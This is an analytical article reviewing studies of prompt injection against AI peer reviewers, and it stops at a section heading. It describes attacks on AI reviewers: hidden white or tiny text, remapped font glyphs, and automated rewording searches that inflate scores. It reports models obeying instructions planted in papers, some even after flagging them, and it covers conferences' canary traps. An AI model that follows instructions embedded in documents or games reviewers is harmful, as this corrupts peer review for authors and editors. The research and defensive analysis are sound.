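Some software reads an image of the page instead, where white text on a white background is invisible. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) tested five ways of reading a PDF. ChatGPT's web service, the programming library PyMuPDF and the document reader Mistral OCR all picked up both white text and tiny text from the file. Mistral OCR missed both when it was given an image of the page. The web service of Google's Gemini also missed both, which suggests that it was reading images too.

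Authors can also hide an instruction in text that looks normal. A font contains a table that links each stored character to the shape shown on the page. By altering this table, an author can make the page show a harmless sentence while the file stores the instruction. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) used this method in its experiments. A model that reads the page as an image should see the same harmless sentence as a person.

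### What the experiments found

The experiments compare an AI reviewer's verdicts on the same paper with and without an added instruction. Keuper gave ten models 1,000 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. Keuper placed the instruction before the extracted text, so this experiment measures how a model responds to an instruction that has already reached it. Zhu and colleagues hid their instructions inside 1,441 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. In *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?*, Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues put small white text on every page of 400 papers from the same two conferences.

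Medical researchers have run similar tests. In *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026) made four versions of one urology paper: a sound one and three with flaws planted in the methods, results or discussion. They repeated each test 30 times. In *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) used Word files of 180 manuscripts on critical care and cardiology, half preprints and half published in journals.

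| Study | AI reviewer | Papers | Criterion | Without instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keuper | GPT-5 mini | 1,000 | Share rated "borderline accept" or better | 54% | 100% |
| Keuper | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,000 | Same | 94% | 100% |
| Keuper | Llama 3.1 70B | 1,000 | Same | 14% | 17% |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | 1,441 | Average rating, 1 to 10 | 6.86 | 7.21 |
| Bonifazi and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 200 (ICLR only) | Number of papers rated 7 | – | About twice as many |
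| Bonifazi and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 400 | Spread of ratings | – | No noticeable rise |
| Choi and colleagues | Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 4 versions of one paper | Share of recommendations to accept | 0% | Nearly 100% |
| Tomazini and colleagues | GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Claude Opus 4 | 77 cases that a model first rejected | Share changed to accept | 0% (by selection) | 75% |

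Tomazini and colleagues found that hidden instructions reversed 608 of 720 recommendations (84.4%). Most of these reversals were from acceptance to rejection, which an author would not want. The researchers always hid an instruction that opposed the model's initial recommendation, and the models initially accepted between 82% and 98% of the manuscripts, so 643 of the 720 instructions asked for rejection. The results for the other 77, which asked for acceptance, add up to 58 successes.

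Even those 58 may include changes that the instruction did not cause, because each model reviewed the clean manuscript only once and a second review might have come out differently. If a model accepts most manuscripts, some of its few rejections are likely to be chance results that a rerun would reverse. This is regressional Goodhart's law applied to the lowest scores instead of the highest.

### Why the same model can resist in one study and give in in another

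Keuper's instruction got every paper past the "borderline accept" mark with GPT-5 mini, while Zhu and colleagues' instruction raised the same model's average rating by only 0.35 points. Part of the difference is that the two studies measured the effect differently. In Zhu and colleagues' study, GPT-5 mini gave 82% of the ICLR papers a 6 or an 8 without any hidden text. A 6 counts as a borderline accept, so hidden text could have moved at most 18% of those papers past Keuper's mark.

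The setups differed too. Zhu and colleagues gave the model a reference paper for each possible rating and told it to give that rating only to papers at least as good. Keuper gave none, but did tell the model that the conference accepts fewer than 25% of submissions. Keuper's instruction was also worded differently and came before the whole paper, where a model could more easily mistake it for part of the reviewer's request. Neither study varied all of these differences separately, so their results don't show which one mattered most.

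Zhu and colleagues tested, within their own setup, whether the instruction's position and the number of times it was repeated mattered. With the instruction at the top of the first page, 62.7% of papers received a rating of 8, compared with 59.2% when it was in the middle of the paper and 61.1% when it was on the last page. They describe this as a U-shaped pattern, but the differences are small. Repeating the instruction three, five, seven or nine times barely changed the average rating.

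Changing what the instruction asked for had a much larger effect. The 0.35-point rise came from a general request for a positive review. When the instruction asked for a specific rating, GPT-5 mini gave a perfect 10 in 30% of cases, though it never gave a 10 with the general request or with no hidden text. An average near 7 is therefore a poor guide to what a more specific instruction could achieve.

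The results for Gemini 2.0 Flash conflict even more sharply. Choi and colleagues found that hidden instructions doubled the average score it gave, from 2.5 to the maximum of 5. Bonifazi and colleagues found hardly any effect and concluded that the model had resisted manipulation, but it may never have received the hidden text. They supplied PDFs, and in Keuper's test white text in PDFs did not reach Gemini's web service. Tomazini and colleagues supplied Word files, and the later Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed 97.8% of its recommendations. The PDF explanation is uncertain, because the older Gemini 1.5 Flash gave somewhat higher ratings to Bonifazi and colleagues' altered PDFs.

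### Lenient reviewers leave little room to rise

A reviewer that already accepts nearly everything cannot accept many more papers. One way to allow for this is to divide the rise by the largest rise that was possible:

g = (a − b) / (100 − b)

Here b is the percentage of papers accepted without the instruction and a is the percentage accepted with it. In Keuper's results, the acceptance rate rose by 46 points for GPT-5 mini and by 6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but g is 1 for both because both rates reached 100%. For Llama 3.1 70B, g is about 0.03.

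The formula becomes unreliable when b is close to 100, because a one-point change then greatly changes g. Keuper also tried an instruction that asked for a bad review, which better shows whether models with a high b can be influenced. The acceptance rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rose only from 98% to 99% with the favorable instruction but fell to 47% with the unfavorable one. Mistral Medium's rate rose from 99% to 100% with the favorable instruction and fell to 0% with the unfavorable one. If only favorable instructions had been tested, these models might have seemed hard to influence.

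This leniency is a problem even when papers contain no hidden instructions. Human reviewers rated the papers in Keuper's study "borderline accept" or better 43% of the time, compared with 94% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Replacing a human reviewer with that model would therefore raise an author's chance of such a rating by 51 percentage points on average, and the hidden instruction would add only 6 more. Zhu and colleagues found that 479 of 500 papers that ICLR had rejected would have counted as acceptable by GPT-5 mini's ratings.

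AI reviewers are not always more generous than people. In Bonifazi and colleagues' study, both Gemini models gave lower average ratings than the human reviewers at both conferences. Ratings can also depend heavily on how the reviewer prompts the model. When Zhu and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to act as an extremely critical reviewer, the share of ICLR papers with a rating of 8 fell from 50% to 7%, a far larger change than their general hidden instruction produced.

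### Newer models, and models that notice

Newer models seem to resist hidden instructions better, though the evidence from these studies is limited. When Zhu and colleagues tried the instruction asking for a perfect rating, the older GPT-4o mini gave a 10 to nearly 57% of papers, compared with 30% for GPT-5 mini. An instruction to list only one weakness worked in up to 81% of cases with the older model and 30% with the newer one.

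A model may also ignore a hidden instruction because it is bad at following instructions. In Keuper's experiment, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek R1 70B and Qwen3 32B barely reacted to either kind of hidden instruction. But in 56% to 70% of cases, they also gave ratings that were not on the conference's scale, even though the prompt listed the valid ratings.

Some better models recognized the manipulation. Claude Opus 4, which hadn't been warned about hidden text, refused on ethical grounds to review 19 of Tomazini and colleagues' 180 manuscripts. GPT-4o mini gave one of Bonifazi and colleagues' papers a 1, the lowest rating, because it had noticed the instruction. Hiding an instruction is therefore risky, since the author doesn't know which model the reviewer will use. The risk has probably grown since these experiments, because fake verification notes often backfired with the 2026 graders in *To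 Jev or Not to Jev*.

A model can notice a hidden instruction and still follow it. In a further round, Tomazini and colleagues told the models to ignore and report any recommendation inside the manuscript. DeepSeek-V3 reported the hidden text in 61.1% of manuscripts, but its recommendation differed from its initial one in 99.4%. Across all four models, the share of reversed recommendations fell only from 84.4% to 76.8%, and the researchers concluded that a warning does not meaningfully help.

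The warning seems to work better against instructions asking for acceptance, the case that matters most in peer review. Among the 77 manuscripts with such instructions, reversals fell from 58 to 31, and for Claude Opus 4 they fell from 15 of 32 to 3 of 32. This improvement is less visible in the overall figure because most of the instructions asked for rejection, and the warning did little against those. The sample is small, and chance reversals are a problem here too.

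Choi and colleagues found that asking for a stricter review was not enough to protect against hidden text in a paper. Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash still recommended acceptance every time. GPT-4o mini almost never recommended acceptance, but it asked for only minor revisions for every manuscript and gave higher scores than it did without the hidden text. Whether the attack worked on GPT-4o mini depends on whether only outright acceptance counts as success.

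### A higher rating, a kinder review and an accepted paper

An instruction can raise the rating without much changing the topics the review covers. Zhu and colleagues sorted the strengths and weaknesses in the reviews by topic and compared how often each topic came up, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of reviews have identical proportions. With the general instruction, GPT-5 mini gave slightly higher ratings, but its reviews diverged from its ordinary ones by only 0.0003 for strengths and 0.0010 for weaknesses. Its ordinary reviews diverged from human reviews by 0.031 for strengths and 0.043 for weaknesses.

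An editor who reads such a review closely could notice that the criticism does not fit the rating. That check fails when the instruction also removes criticism, as the request for a single weakness often did. In Choi and colleagues' study, hidden text made the reviews less useful even to someone who ignored the rating, because the models became less likely to find the planted flaws. The share of reviews that identified every flaw in the methods section fell from 56.3% to 25.6%.

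None of the five experiments tested whether a hidden instruction changes an editor's decision. For that to happen, a reviewer has to give the file to a model, the software has to extract the hidden text, and the model has to follow it. The reviewer then has to pass on the model's output without correcting it, and the editor has to give it enough weight against the other reviews to change the decision.

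Some of these steps are fairly likely. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that 21% of the reviews at one AI conference in 2025 were probably AI-generated. If each of a paper's four reviewers independently had a 21% chance of using a model in this way, the chance that at least one did so would be

1 − (1 − 0.21)⁴ ≈ 61%

But one AI reviewer among four has a limited effect. If the instruction raises that reviewer's rating from 5 to 8, the paper's average rises by 0.75 points, which could decide a borderline case. A rise of 0.35 in one rating moves the average by less than 0.1 and would seldom matter. Both calculations assume that the other three reviewers are human and that the editor decides by the average, which many editors would not do.

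### How common hidden instructions are

The counts of 17 and 18 papers are lower bounds, and they don't measure what share of papers contain hidden instructions. They cover only preprints on one public server. Journals usually keep submissions confidential, and a rejected manuscript may never become public.

The public version of a paper may differ from the one the reviewers received. Brown's example was in the preprint but not in the journal article, so someone who checked only the article would have missed it. The instruction in the retracted Taylor & Francis paper was added during revision, so a preprint of the first submission, if there had been one, could have lacked it. An author can also remove the text once the reviews are in.

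The search method also misses cases. Brown searched Google Scholar for phrases typical of such prompts, then searched the PDF for a telltale word. This could miss instructions with wording the searcher hasn't thought of, or instructions that appear only in an image, where the search engine may not extract the text. Hidden text in reviewers' copies may not come from the authors, since Semafor also reports that conference organizers have planted some to catch reviewers who use AI. A reliable estimate would require journals and conferences to check the original submissions in their files, including rejected ones.

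## Can authors raise an AI reviewer's score by rewording alone?

Authors can also try to influence an AI reviewer openly, by rewording a paper's visible text without changing the research. Conferences forbid hidden instructions, but every author rewords, and an editor can't find any trace of it in the file. In experiments from 2026, AI ratings rose clearly when a program tried many versions of a paper and kept the ones that scored best, but much less when a program kept editing in response to the AI reviewer's comments. The researchers disagree about how much of the rise the papers deserved, and nobody in these experiments asked experts to rate the papers before and after the rewording.

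### Edits that experts would not reward

A group led from the University of Oxford, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, put the idea into a formula. V(x) is the merit that careful expert reviewers would agree a paper x has, and f(x) is the AI reviewer's rating. The author looks for a new version x′ such that

f(x′) is much higher than f(x), while |V(x′) − V(x)| ≤ ε

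The rewording must raise the AI rating a lot while changing expert judgement by no more than a small tolerance, ε, and the new version must read like ordinary scientific prose. Since V is true quality as experts would judge it, nearly all of the rise is then error.

The tolerance, ε, represents the ordinary noise in human reviewing, but Li and colleagues don't specify its value. This leaves a gap in the argument, because human reviewing is very noisy. If ε were one point on a ten-point scale, an edit that raised experts' rating of a paper by 0.9 points would still count as leaving its merit unchanged.

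### Rewriting only the abstract

Li and colleagues used 100 papers. Forty were rejected submissions to ICLR 2025, 40 were rejected submissions to Agents4Science, a conference that accepts AI-generated papers, and 20 came from the journal *Nature Communications*. The researchers changed only the abstract, which made up about 3.5% of the text of the conference papers. A language model rewrote it in one of three styles:

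- *Meaning-preserving*: the same content in different words. The model that did the rewriting also checked that the meaning had stayed the same.
- *Rewriting*: a new abstract based on a summary of the whole paper.
- *Overclaiming*: an abstract that presents the contribution as more important than the paper may support.

The search usually ran for five rounds. In each round, the model wrote four versions, the AI reviewer rated each one six times, and the version with the highest average score became the new starting point if it beat the current one. For a ten-page conference paper, this took about five minutes and cost about a dollar.

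A search like this also favors versions that got lucky ratings, so the researchers measured the result with separate reviews, eight of the original paper and eight of the final version. They counted the rewording as a success if the average rating rose and a one-sided test comparing the two sets gave a p-value below 0.05.

In the main results, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash reviewed the 80 rejected papers. The attack succeeded for about 38% of papers, counting the best of the three styles for each. Among the successes, the average rating on a ten-point scale rose by 1.31 points with Gemini and 0.88 with GPT. Rewriting was the most effective single style. Abstracts tuned on one model also raised ratings from other models, though less often.

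The attack worked best on the papers that the AI reviewer had rated lowest. It succeeded on more than half of the clearly rejected papers and on fewer than 30% of the borderline ones. The rating scale may exaggerate the difference between the two groups' score gains. ICLR's form defines only the ratings 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, so the next defined rating is two points above a 3 but only one point above a 5.

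### How much of the rise could be luck?

A test at the 5% level reports a success 5% of the time when nothing has changed. Three styles give each paper three chances. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false success would be

1 − (1 − 0.05)³ ≈ 14%

Whether this applies depends on how the researchers picked the best of the three. If they used the ratings from the search, before drawing the final reviews, each paper had only one final test and the rate stays at 5%. If they picked the winner after seeing the final results, the rate could approach 14%. Li and colleagues don't say which they did, and they mention no correction for multiple tests.

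Luck cannot explain the main result in either case. A 14% rate of false successes would produce about 11 among 80 papers, but the attack succeeded for about 30. The true rate would also be somewhat below 14%, because all three tests use the same eight reviews of the original paper and so tend to succeed or fail together.

The study also found that the average rating rose, significantly or not, for more than 60% of papers. This is weaker evidence that rewording works, and it is no evidence if the researchers picked the best style after seeing the ratings. If the original and its three rewrites were equally good, each would have the same chance of getting the highest average, so at least one rewrite would beat the original 75% of the time, or somewhat less often if averages tie.

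The gains of 1.31 and 0.88 points are also higher than an author could expect, because they cover only papers that passed the test. A paper is more likely to pass if its final reviews happened to be generous, which is another case of regressional Goodhart's law. If the other 62% of papers did not change on average, the gain across all 80 would be about 0.5 points with Gemini and 0.3 with GPT.

For the *Nature Communications* papers, the researchers tried only the rewriting style, so they did not pick the best of three. It succeeded on four of the 20 papers (20%) with Gemini and one (5%) with GPT. The test would be expected to pass one paper by chance, so the evidence about journal papers rests on the four papers that succeeded with Gemini. Li and colleagues suggest that the effect was weaker because these papers are longer, so the abstract is only about 1.5% of the text.

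### Rewriting everything except the evidence

Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, let a program edit much more of each paper. They divided the text into three zones:

- *Free*: the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion. The program could rewrite these but not add scientific claims that the original paper did not support.
- *Limited*: descriptions of the methods and analysis of the results. The program could rephrase or reorganize them but had to keep the facts.
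- *Fixed*: data, tables, figures, equations, proofs and numerical results. The program could not change these.

The researchers collected over 500 recent preprints on machine learning and related fields, and left out papers that AI reviewers rated very low or very high. For each paper, the program read three AI reviews, chose from more than 20 editing strategies, revised the text and obtained three new reviews. It kept a revision only if the score was better than that of the best version so far and the reviews' wording also became more favorable. It repeated these steps for up to eight rounds.

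Yang and colleagues counted a success when a paper's average rating rose by at least one point on the ten-point scale:

| AI reviewer | Average rating before | Average rating after | Papers that gained at least one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | 58.4% |

Across the three models, the success rate was 75.1% and the mean gain was 1.21 points. Unlike the gains in the Oxford study, this mean includes the failures.

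Most of the gain came from the repeated search. On a smaller set of papers with Claude Sonnet 4 as the reviewer, a single rewrite of the whole paper after one round of reviews raised the rating by only 0.33 points. Eight rounds on the abstract alone raised it by 0.46, and the full system raised it by 1.53.

Stressing a paper's strengths worked more reliably than answering criticisms. The researchers had another AI grader compare the reviews before and after each round of revision. The praise became stronger in 86.1% of rounds, while the criticism became milder in 68.4% and harsher in 31.6%. The overall rating sometimes rose even when the criticism became harsher. Revisions that changed how the paper described its relation to earlier work were included in a new best version 49.3% of the time, compared with 27.8% for revisions that polished sentences.

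This is likely because many criticisms concern something rewording can't change, such as a missing experiment. Yang and colleagues found that ratings for papers with such gaps stopped rising at around 5.0 to 5.5, at or just below the borderline. So the AI reviewers responded to the evidence to some extent.

Choosing the version with the highest score can favor one that got lucky ratings. This is a bigger concern here than in the Oxford study, because Yang and colleagues do not describe reviewing the winning version again. A rough calculation suggests that the effect is small. In their data, the standard deviation of repeated ratings of the same paper averaged at most 0.28 points, so the standard deviation for an average of three ratings is about 0.28 / √3 ≈ 0.16. If eight versions were equally good and the noise were normally distributed, the highest-scoring one would be rated about 0.23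 points too high. That is well below the gain of 1.47 points for the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.

A better check is to give the finished papers to a different AI reviewer, whose random errors could not have affected the search. Yang and colleagues did this on a subset of papers that had gained an average of 1.42 points with the original reviewer. With a different reviewer, the average gain was 0.88 points, or about 62% as large. The results varied widely, though. Papers tuned on Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 1.93 points with Claude Sonnet 4, while papers tuned on GPT-5 mini gained only 0.13 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

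### Ten rounds of editing without picking winners

Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, found a much smaller effect. They used 984 papers from ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for language technology conferences and rates papers from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. In each of ten rounds, the open model Qwen3.6-35B reviewed each paper and a program edited it in response. The strictest setting allowed only superficial edits, while the loosest allowed any change that might help, including inventing results.

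The researchers also had the model review the unedited papers again ten times, which gives the amount of change to expect from noise alone:

| Treatment | Rating rose | Stayed the same | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits, only new reviews | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Superficial edits only | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| General request to improve the paper | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Any edits, including invented results | 36% | 36% | 28% |

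After superficial editing, 36% of the papers got a higher rating, but more than a quarter did so without any edits (first row). Editing added nine percentage points to the share that rose and took six from the share that fell. The difference is statistically clear, but the effect is small (Cohen's d = 0.20).

Allowing the editing model to invent results did not raise scores more than superficial editing did. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that the additions may have contradicted other parts of the paper, or that the model's safety training limited what it invented. The model mostly added descriptions of methods and experiments, and rarely invented specific evidence.

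The main difference from the other two studies is probably selection. *Review Arcade* carried every edit forward into the next round, whether or not the rating had gone up. In the study by Yang and colleagues, only 30.8% of rounds produced a new best version, and the program discarded the other revisions. If it had kept them all, the many unhelpful revisions would have diluted the few that worked. The studies also used different AI reviewers, rating scales and definitions of success, so selection may not explain the whole gap.

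An author who asks a chatbot for a review and revises accordingly is in much the same position as the program in *Review Arcade*, and can expect little gain. A large gain seems to require a script that tests many versions and discards most of them, though the Oxford group's costs suggest that almost any author could afford to run one.

### Did the papers' merit stay the same?

Li and colleagues assumed that rewriting the abstract did not change the paper's merit, and they did not measure merit with human readers. They reasoned that the abstract is a small part of the paper and that the methods, results and conclusions in the main text had not changed. How well this assumption holds depends on the style of rewriting.

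Overclaiming does not fit the assumption of unchanged merit well, because an expert who reads an inflated abstract and then the paper should mark the paper down. If overclaiming lowers true quality, Q, by 0.5 and the AI rating still rises by 1, the error grows by 1.5, which makes the AI reviewer look worse than if merit had stayed the same. The overclaiming style may have been milder than its name suggests, since the researchers also told the model to keep its claims realistic and avoid exaggeration.

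The rewriting style has the opposite problem, because its instructions asked for a clearer, more precise and better motivated abstract. If the model followed them, Q rose and the papers deserved part of their gain in score. This style was the most effective, so the study's strongest result is also the one that a real improvement could most easily explain. The meaning-preserving style is a cleaner test, although only the rewriting model checked that the meaning was preserved.

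Yang and colleagues had three people compare 30 pairs of original and revised papers without knowing which was which. The readers rated each of five aspects of the content 2 if it was the same in both versions, 1 if it was partly different or unclear, and 0 if it was materially different. The average rating was 1.93 for the papers' experimental setup but 0.97 for their main claims. Only 20 of the 30 pairs met the researchers' threshold for preserved content.

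Yang and colleagues conclude from this that the framing changed but the science did not. But part of a reviewer's job is to assess what a paper claims to have shown, so different claims are some reason to give a different rating. The readers also judged only whether the versions matched, not which was better.

Several of the program's strategies would change an expert's judgement too. One removes admissions that the experiments are insufficient, which leaves readers worse informed. Another scales back overstated claims, which most experts would welcome. In the study's main example, the AI reviewer listed a paper's lack of a computational cost analysis as a weakness. The program added such an analysis to the discussion, and the reviewer no longer listed the weakness. Adding the missing analysis seems a reasonable way to resolve the weakness, although the researchers present it as having disappeared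 without being resolved.

### Does clearer writing deserve a higher mark?

The obvious objection to all these experiments is that good reviewers reward clear writing. ICLR's review form has a separate score for presentation. In their survey of the field, *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that if a score changes while the scientific content does not, the AI reviewer is sensitive to presentation, but this alone doesn't show whether the rewording manipulated the reviewer or made the paper clearer.

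Li and colleagues' first reply is that the new abstracts were no more fluent than the originals. They measured fluency by how well an older language model, GPT-2 XL, could predict the text, and the abstracts in the rewriting style were slightly less predictable. This reply is weak because predictable text isn't necessarily clear. A sentence that gives an exact result is harder to predict than a vague one, and usually more helpful.

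Their second reply is better. The scores for soundness and contribution rose more than the score for presentation, and a new abstract cannot make an experiment sounder. But ICLR's definition of soundness includes whether the evidence supports the paper's central claims, so an abstract that states those claims more exactly could earn a somewhat higher soundness score.

Yang and colleagues accept that clarity can deserve credit, but argue that the AI reviewers gave credit for better science when only the presentation had improved. In their main example, the first review criticized a paper for testing its method on only two datasets. The revised paper called the same two datasets "complementary data regimes", and the new review repeated that phrase as a strength. The new review still included a milder version of the criticism, but the overall rating rose from 3 to 6. A human reviewer might also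 accept a good explanation of why two datasets are enough, but we would expect them to ask whether it was true.

The researchers chose this one example, and they concede that there is no clear line between clarification and manipulation. A new account of related work might describe a paper's novelty fairly or overstate it. Nobody can tell which from the wording alone, because that depends on whether the account fits the research.

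More recently, Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, avoided the problem of selection by not searching for high scores. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 ICLR 2026 papers in fixed styles, told it to keep the scientific content, and compared the ratings from six AI reviewers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The same papers consistently scored higher in a confident style than in a cautious one. Whether the English sounded native mattered much less.

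Better writing is a less plausible explanation here, since both the confident and cautious versions were meant to be grammatical, professional prose. But the cautious versions were further from normal writing. The original papers had 1.5 hedging expressions, such as "may" or "appears", per thousand words, while the confident versions had 0.8 and the cautious ones 13.6. So the AI reviewers may have been penalizing unusually heavy hedging more than rewarding confidence. Hedging can also change what a sentence claims, and Vasu and colleagues used automatic measures, not human readers, to check that the content stayed the same.

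Vasu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language proficiency and writing style also influenced human reviews. An AI reviewer could therefore fall short of an ideal expert and still be no easier to sway than the person it replaces.

The direct way to settle the dispute is to have human reviewers rate both versions without knowing which is which. Hatzel and colleagues call for such a study, though they consider it virtually impossible to arrange once a paper has been edited. The number of reviews needed could be manageable. If individual ratings vary around a paper's merit with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and one person reviews each version of each paper, about 140 papers, or 280 reviews, would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of half a point.

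## What have conferences and journals done about it?

Conferences have acted mostly against hidden instructions and done little about rewording. For 2026, three of the largest machine-learning conferences banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers, but they disagreed about whether reviewers may use AI. Two of the three also hid their own instructions in the submitted papers to catch reviewers who used AI against the rules. A fourth conference gave every paper an official AI review.

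### The rules in 2026

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) bans any text that authors insert to manipulate a language model. Under its *Peer-review Ethics*, a hidden instruction in one paper can lead ICML to reject everything that paper's authors submitted, even if some of them did not know about it.

ICLR treats a request for praise hidden in a paper as collusion. It holds reviewers responsible for whatever their AI tools write, so if the request produces a positive review, ICLR considers the author to have asked for a favor and the reviewer to have granted it, even though the two never spoke. Both can face penalties. If the request fails, ICLR still counts it as attempted collusion by the author.

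NeurIPS (2026) is the only one of the three whose rules address rewording. Its organizers ban hidden instructions but describe a "gray zone" in which authors adjust their text so that a language model will review it favorably. They set no penalty for this and only ask reviewers who may use AI to keep the possibility in mind, partly to protect authors "who wrote their papers for people and not for machines." Reviewers can't do much with this advice because rewording leaves no trace.

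The rules for reviewers differ more:

| Venue | What reviewers may do with AI |
|---|---|
| ICML, Policy A | Nothing, apart from incidental use in tools such as spelling checkers and web search |
| ICML, Policy B | Ask questions about the paper, find related work and polish the finished review, but not ask for a summary, a judgement or a draft |
| ICLR | Use it if they disclose it, protect the paper's confidentiality and answer for the result |
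| NeurIPS | Nothing, except with the conference's own tool on specified papers |
| Nature Portfolio journals | Use it if they disclose it, but not upload the manuscript to outside services |
| Taylor & Francis journals | Improve the language of a review |

The NeurIPS exception is for an experiment that requires consent from both reviewers and authors. NeurIPS randomly assigns each of a participating reviewer's papers to one of three conditions: no AI, a language model with minimal guidance, or a language model with structured guidance. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, then assess the reviews without knowing which condition produced them.

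### How ICML caught reviewers who had agreed not to use AI

ICML offered two policies because its reviewers were split. In November 2025 the organizers surveyed 500 people who had reviewed for the previous conference, and 74 answered. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, report that about 40% of respondents strongly preferred a complete ban when acting as reviewers, and about 30% strongly preferred the permissive policy. About half said that as authors they would require reviewers of their papers to avoid AI. With only 74 responses, each percentage has a margin of error of about 11 points.

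Authors could therefore insist on Policy A for their paper, and reviewers stated which policy they preferred. ICML assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said that either would do. It then tested whether they kept to it, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain:

1. The organizers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases.
2. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random and hid an instruction in the PDF telling a language model to include both in its review.
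3. They looked for reviews that contained both of the paper's phrases.
4. A person checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had only been pointing out the hidden text.

ICML found the phrases in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. It deleted these reviews. It also removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases.

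The harshest penalty was for reviewers who had their own papers at the conference. ICML requires authors to nominate one of themselves as a reviewer for each paper they submit. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 had been nominated this way, and ICML rejected the 497 papers tied to their nominations, about 2% of all submissions. The statement originally linked the 497 papers to all 506 reviewers, which the organizers corrected on 26 March. The rejections also affected co-authors who had reviewed nothing or had followed the rules.

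With penalties this severe, false accusations would be a serious problem. The organizers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at 0.0001. A rough calculation shows why it can be so low. Suppose an honest review happens to contain five of the 170,000 phrases. The chance that both of its paper's phrases are among those five is about

(5 / 170,000)² ≈ 1 in 1.2 billion

If 795 reviews were about 1% of the total, ICML had roughly 80,000 reviews, and the chance of even one such coincidence among them would be about 0.00007. ICML drew the phrases at random for each paper, so a reviewer's writing style hardly affects the result. Style would have a large effect if ICML had used software that judges whether a text sounds like AI, but it did not.

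The method misses many more people than it wrongly accuses. Reviewers could avoid it by rewriting the model's text or removing the instruction, and they knew about the trap for almost the whole review period. Agarwal and colleagues say it may catch only the most careless cases, in which someone gives the PDF to a model and pastes the output into the review form. So the 1% is a minimum, and it doesn't cover Policy B reviewers who let a model do their judging.

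The trap works only because text inside a paper can steer the model that reads it, the same weakness that authors exploit when they hide a request for praise. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed ICML's instruction more than 80% of the time. They may follow requests for top ratings less often, because a request to include an odd phrase is harmless and models are less likely to refuse it. If developers train models to ignore instructions inside documents, both the trap and the hidden requests for praise will stop working.

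### At NeurIPS, some reviewers blamed the authors

NeurIPS also hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers in 2026. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, sometimes converts PDFs to Word files, which makes some hidden text visible. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), he found an instruction in the first of the eight papers he had to review, assumed its authors had put it there, and rejected the paper. He changed his mind only after finding hidden text in a second paper and seeing other researchers discuss it on Reddit.

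It was a reasonable mistake, since NeurIPS forbids authors to do what Auer thought they had done. The organizing committee says it replies to every reviewer who reports the text and tells them not to penalize the paper. But a reviewer who gives the paper a low rating without reporting the text never gets this explanation, and Auer thinks other papers may have been rejected this way.

A notice to all reviewers would have prevented most of the confusion. But the committee told The Transmitter that it could not discuss the instructions in detail "without eroding the effectiveness of this intervention." ICML's trap caught 506 people while it was public knowledge, which suggests that secrecy matters less than the committee implied.

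The NeurIPS trap may also be more likely than ICML's to flag honest reviewers. One of its telltale phrases was "The claims of the paper", which a person could easily write. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed. If NeurIPS reused a few ordinary phrases instead of drawing rare ones for each paper, ICML's estimate of false accusations doesn't apply to NeurIPS.

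### Authors who say they were setting a trap

Some authors whose hidden instructions were discovered in 2025 said that they, too, had only wanted to catch reviewers using AI. An anonymous author interviewed in *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, compared the hidden text to hot sauce that someone puts in their own lunch to catch a colleague who keeps stealing it, because nothing happens if nobody breaks the rules.

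ICML had already rejected this argument in a 2025 statement, which Willison (2025) quotes. ICML wrote that an author who offers a reviewer a bribe is guilty of misconduct, even though the reviewer is not supposed to take bribes. In the same statement, ICML accepted hidden prompts meant to detect AI use.

Whether the author's defence holds depends on what the hidden text asks for. If it asks for praise, it gets the author a better review and does the careless reviewer no harm, unlike hot sauce added to food, which hurts the thief and gains the owner nothing.

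Asking for praise is also a poor way to detect AI, because human reviewers write plenty of favorable reviews too. Asking for an unusual phrase would have given much stronger evidence without requesting a higher rating, so an author who only wanted to catch careless reviewers had no reason to ask for praise.

An author who hides a neutral phrase has a much better case, especially if they tell someone beforehand. The anonymous author had not even told their co-authors. But ICML's 2026 rules forbid "any attempts at prompt injection" and make no exception for authors who want to detect AI use, so hiding even a neutral phrase would now be risky.

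### Do traps damage trust?

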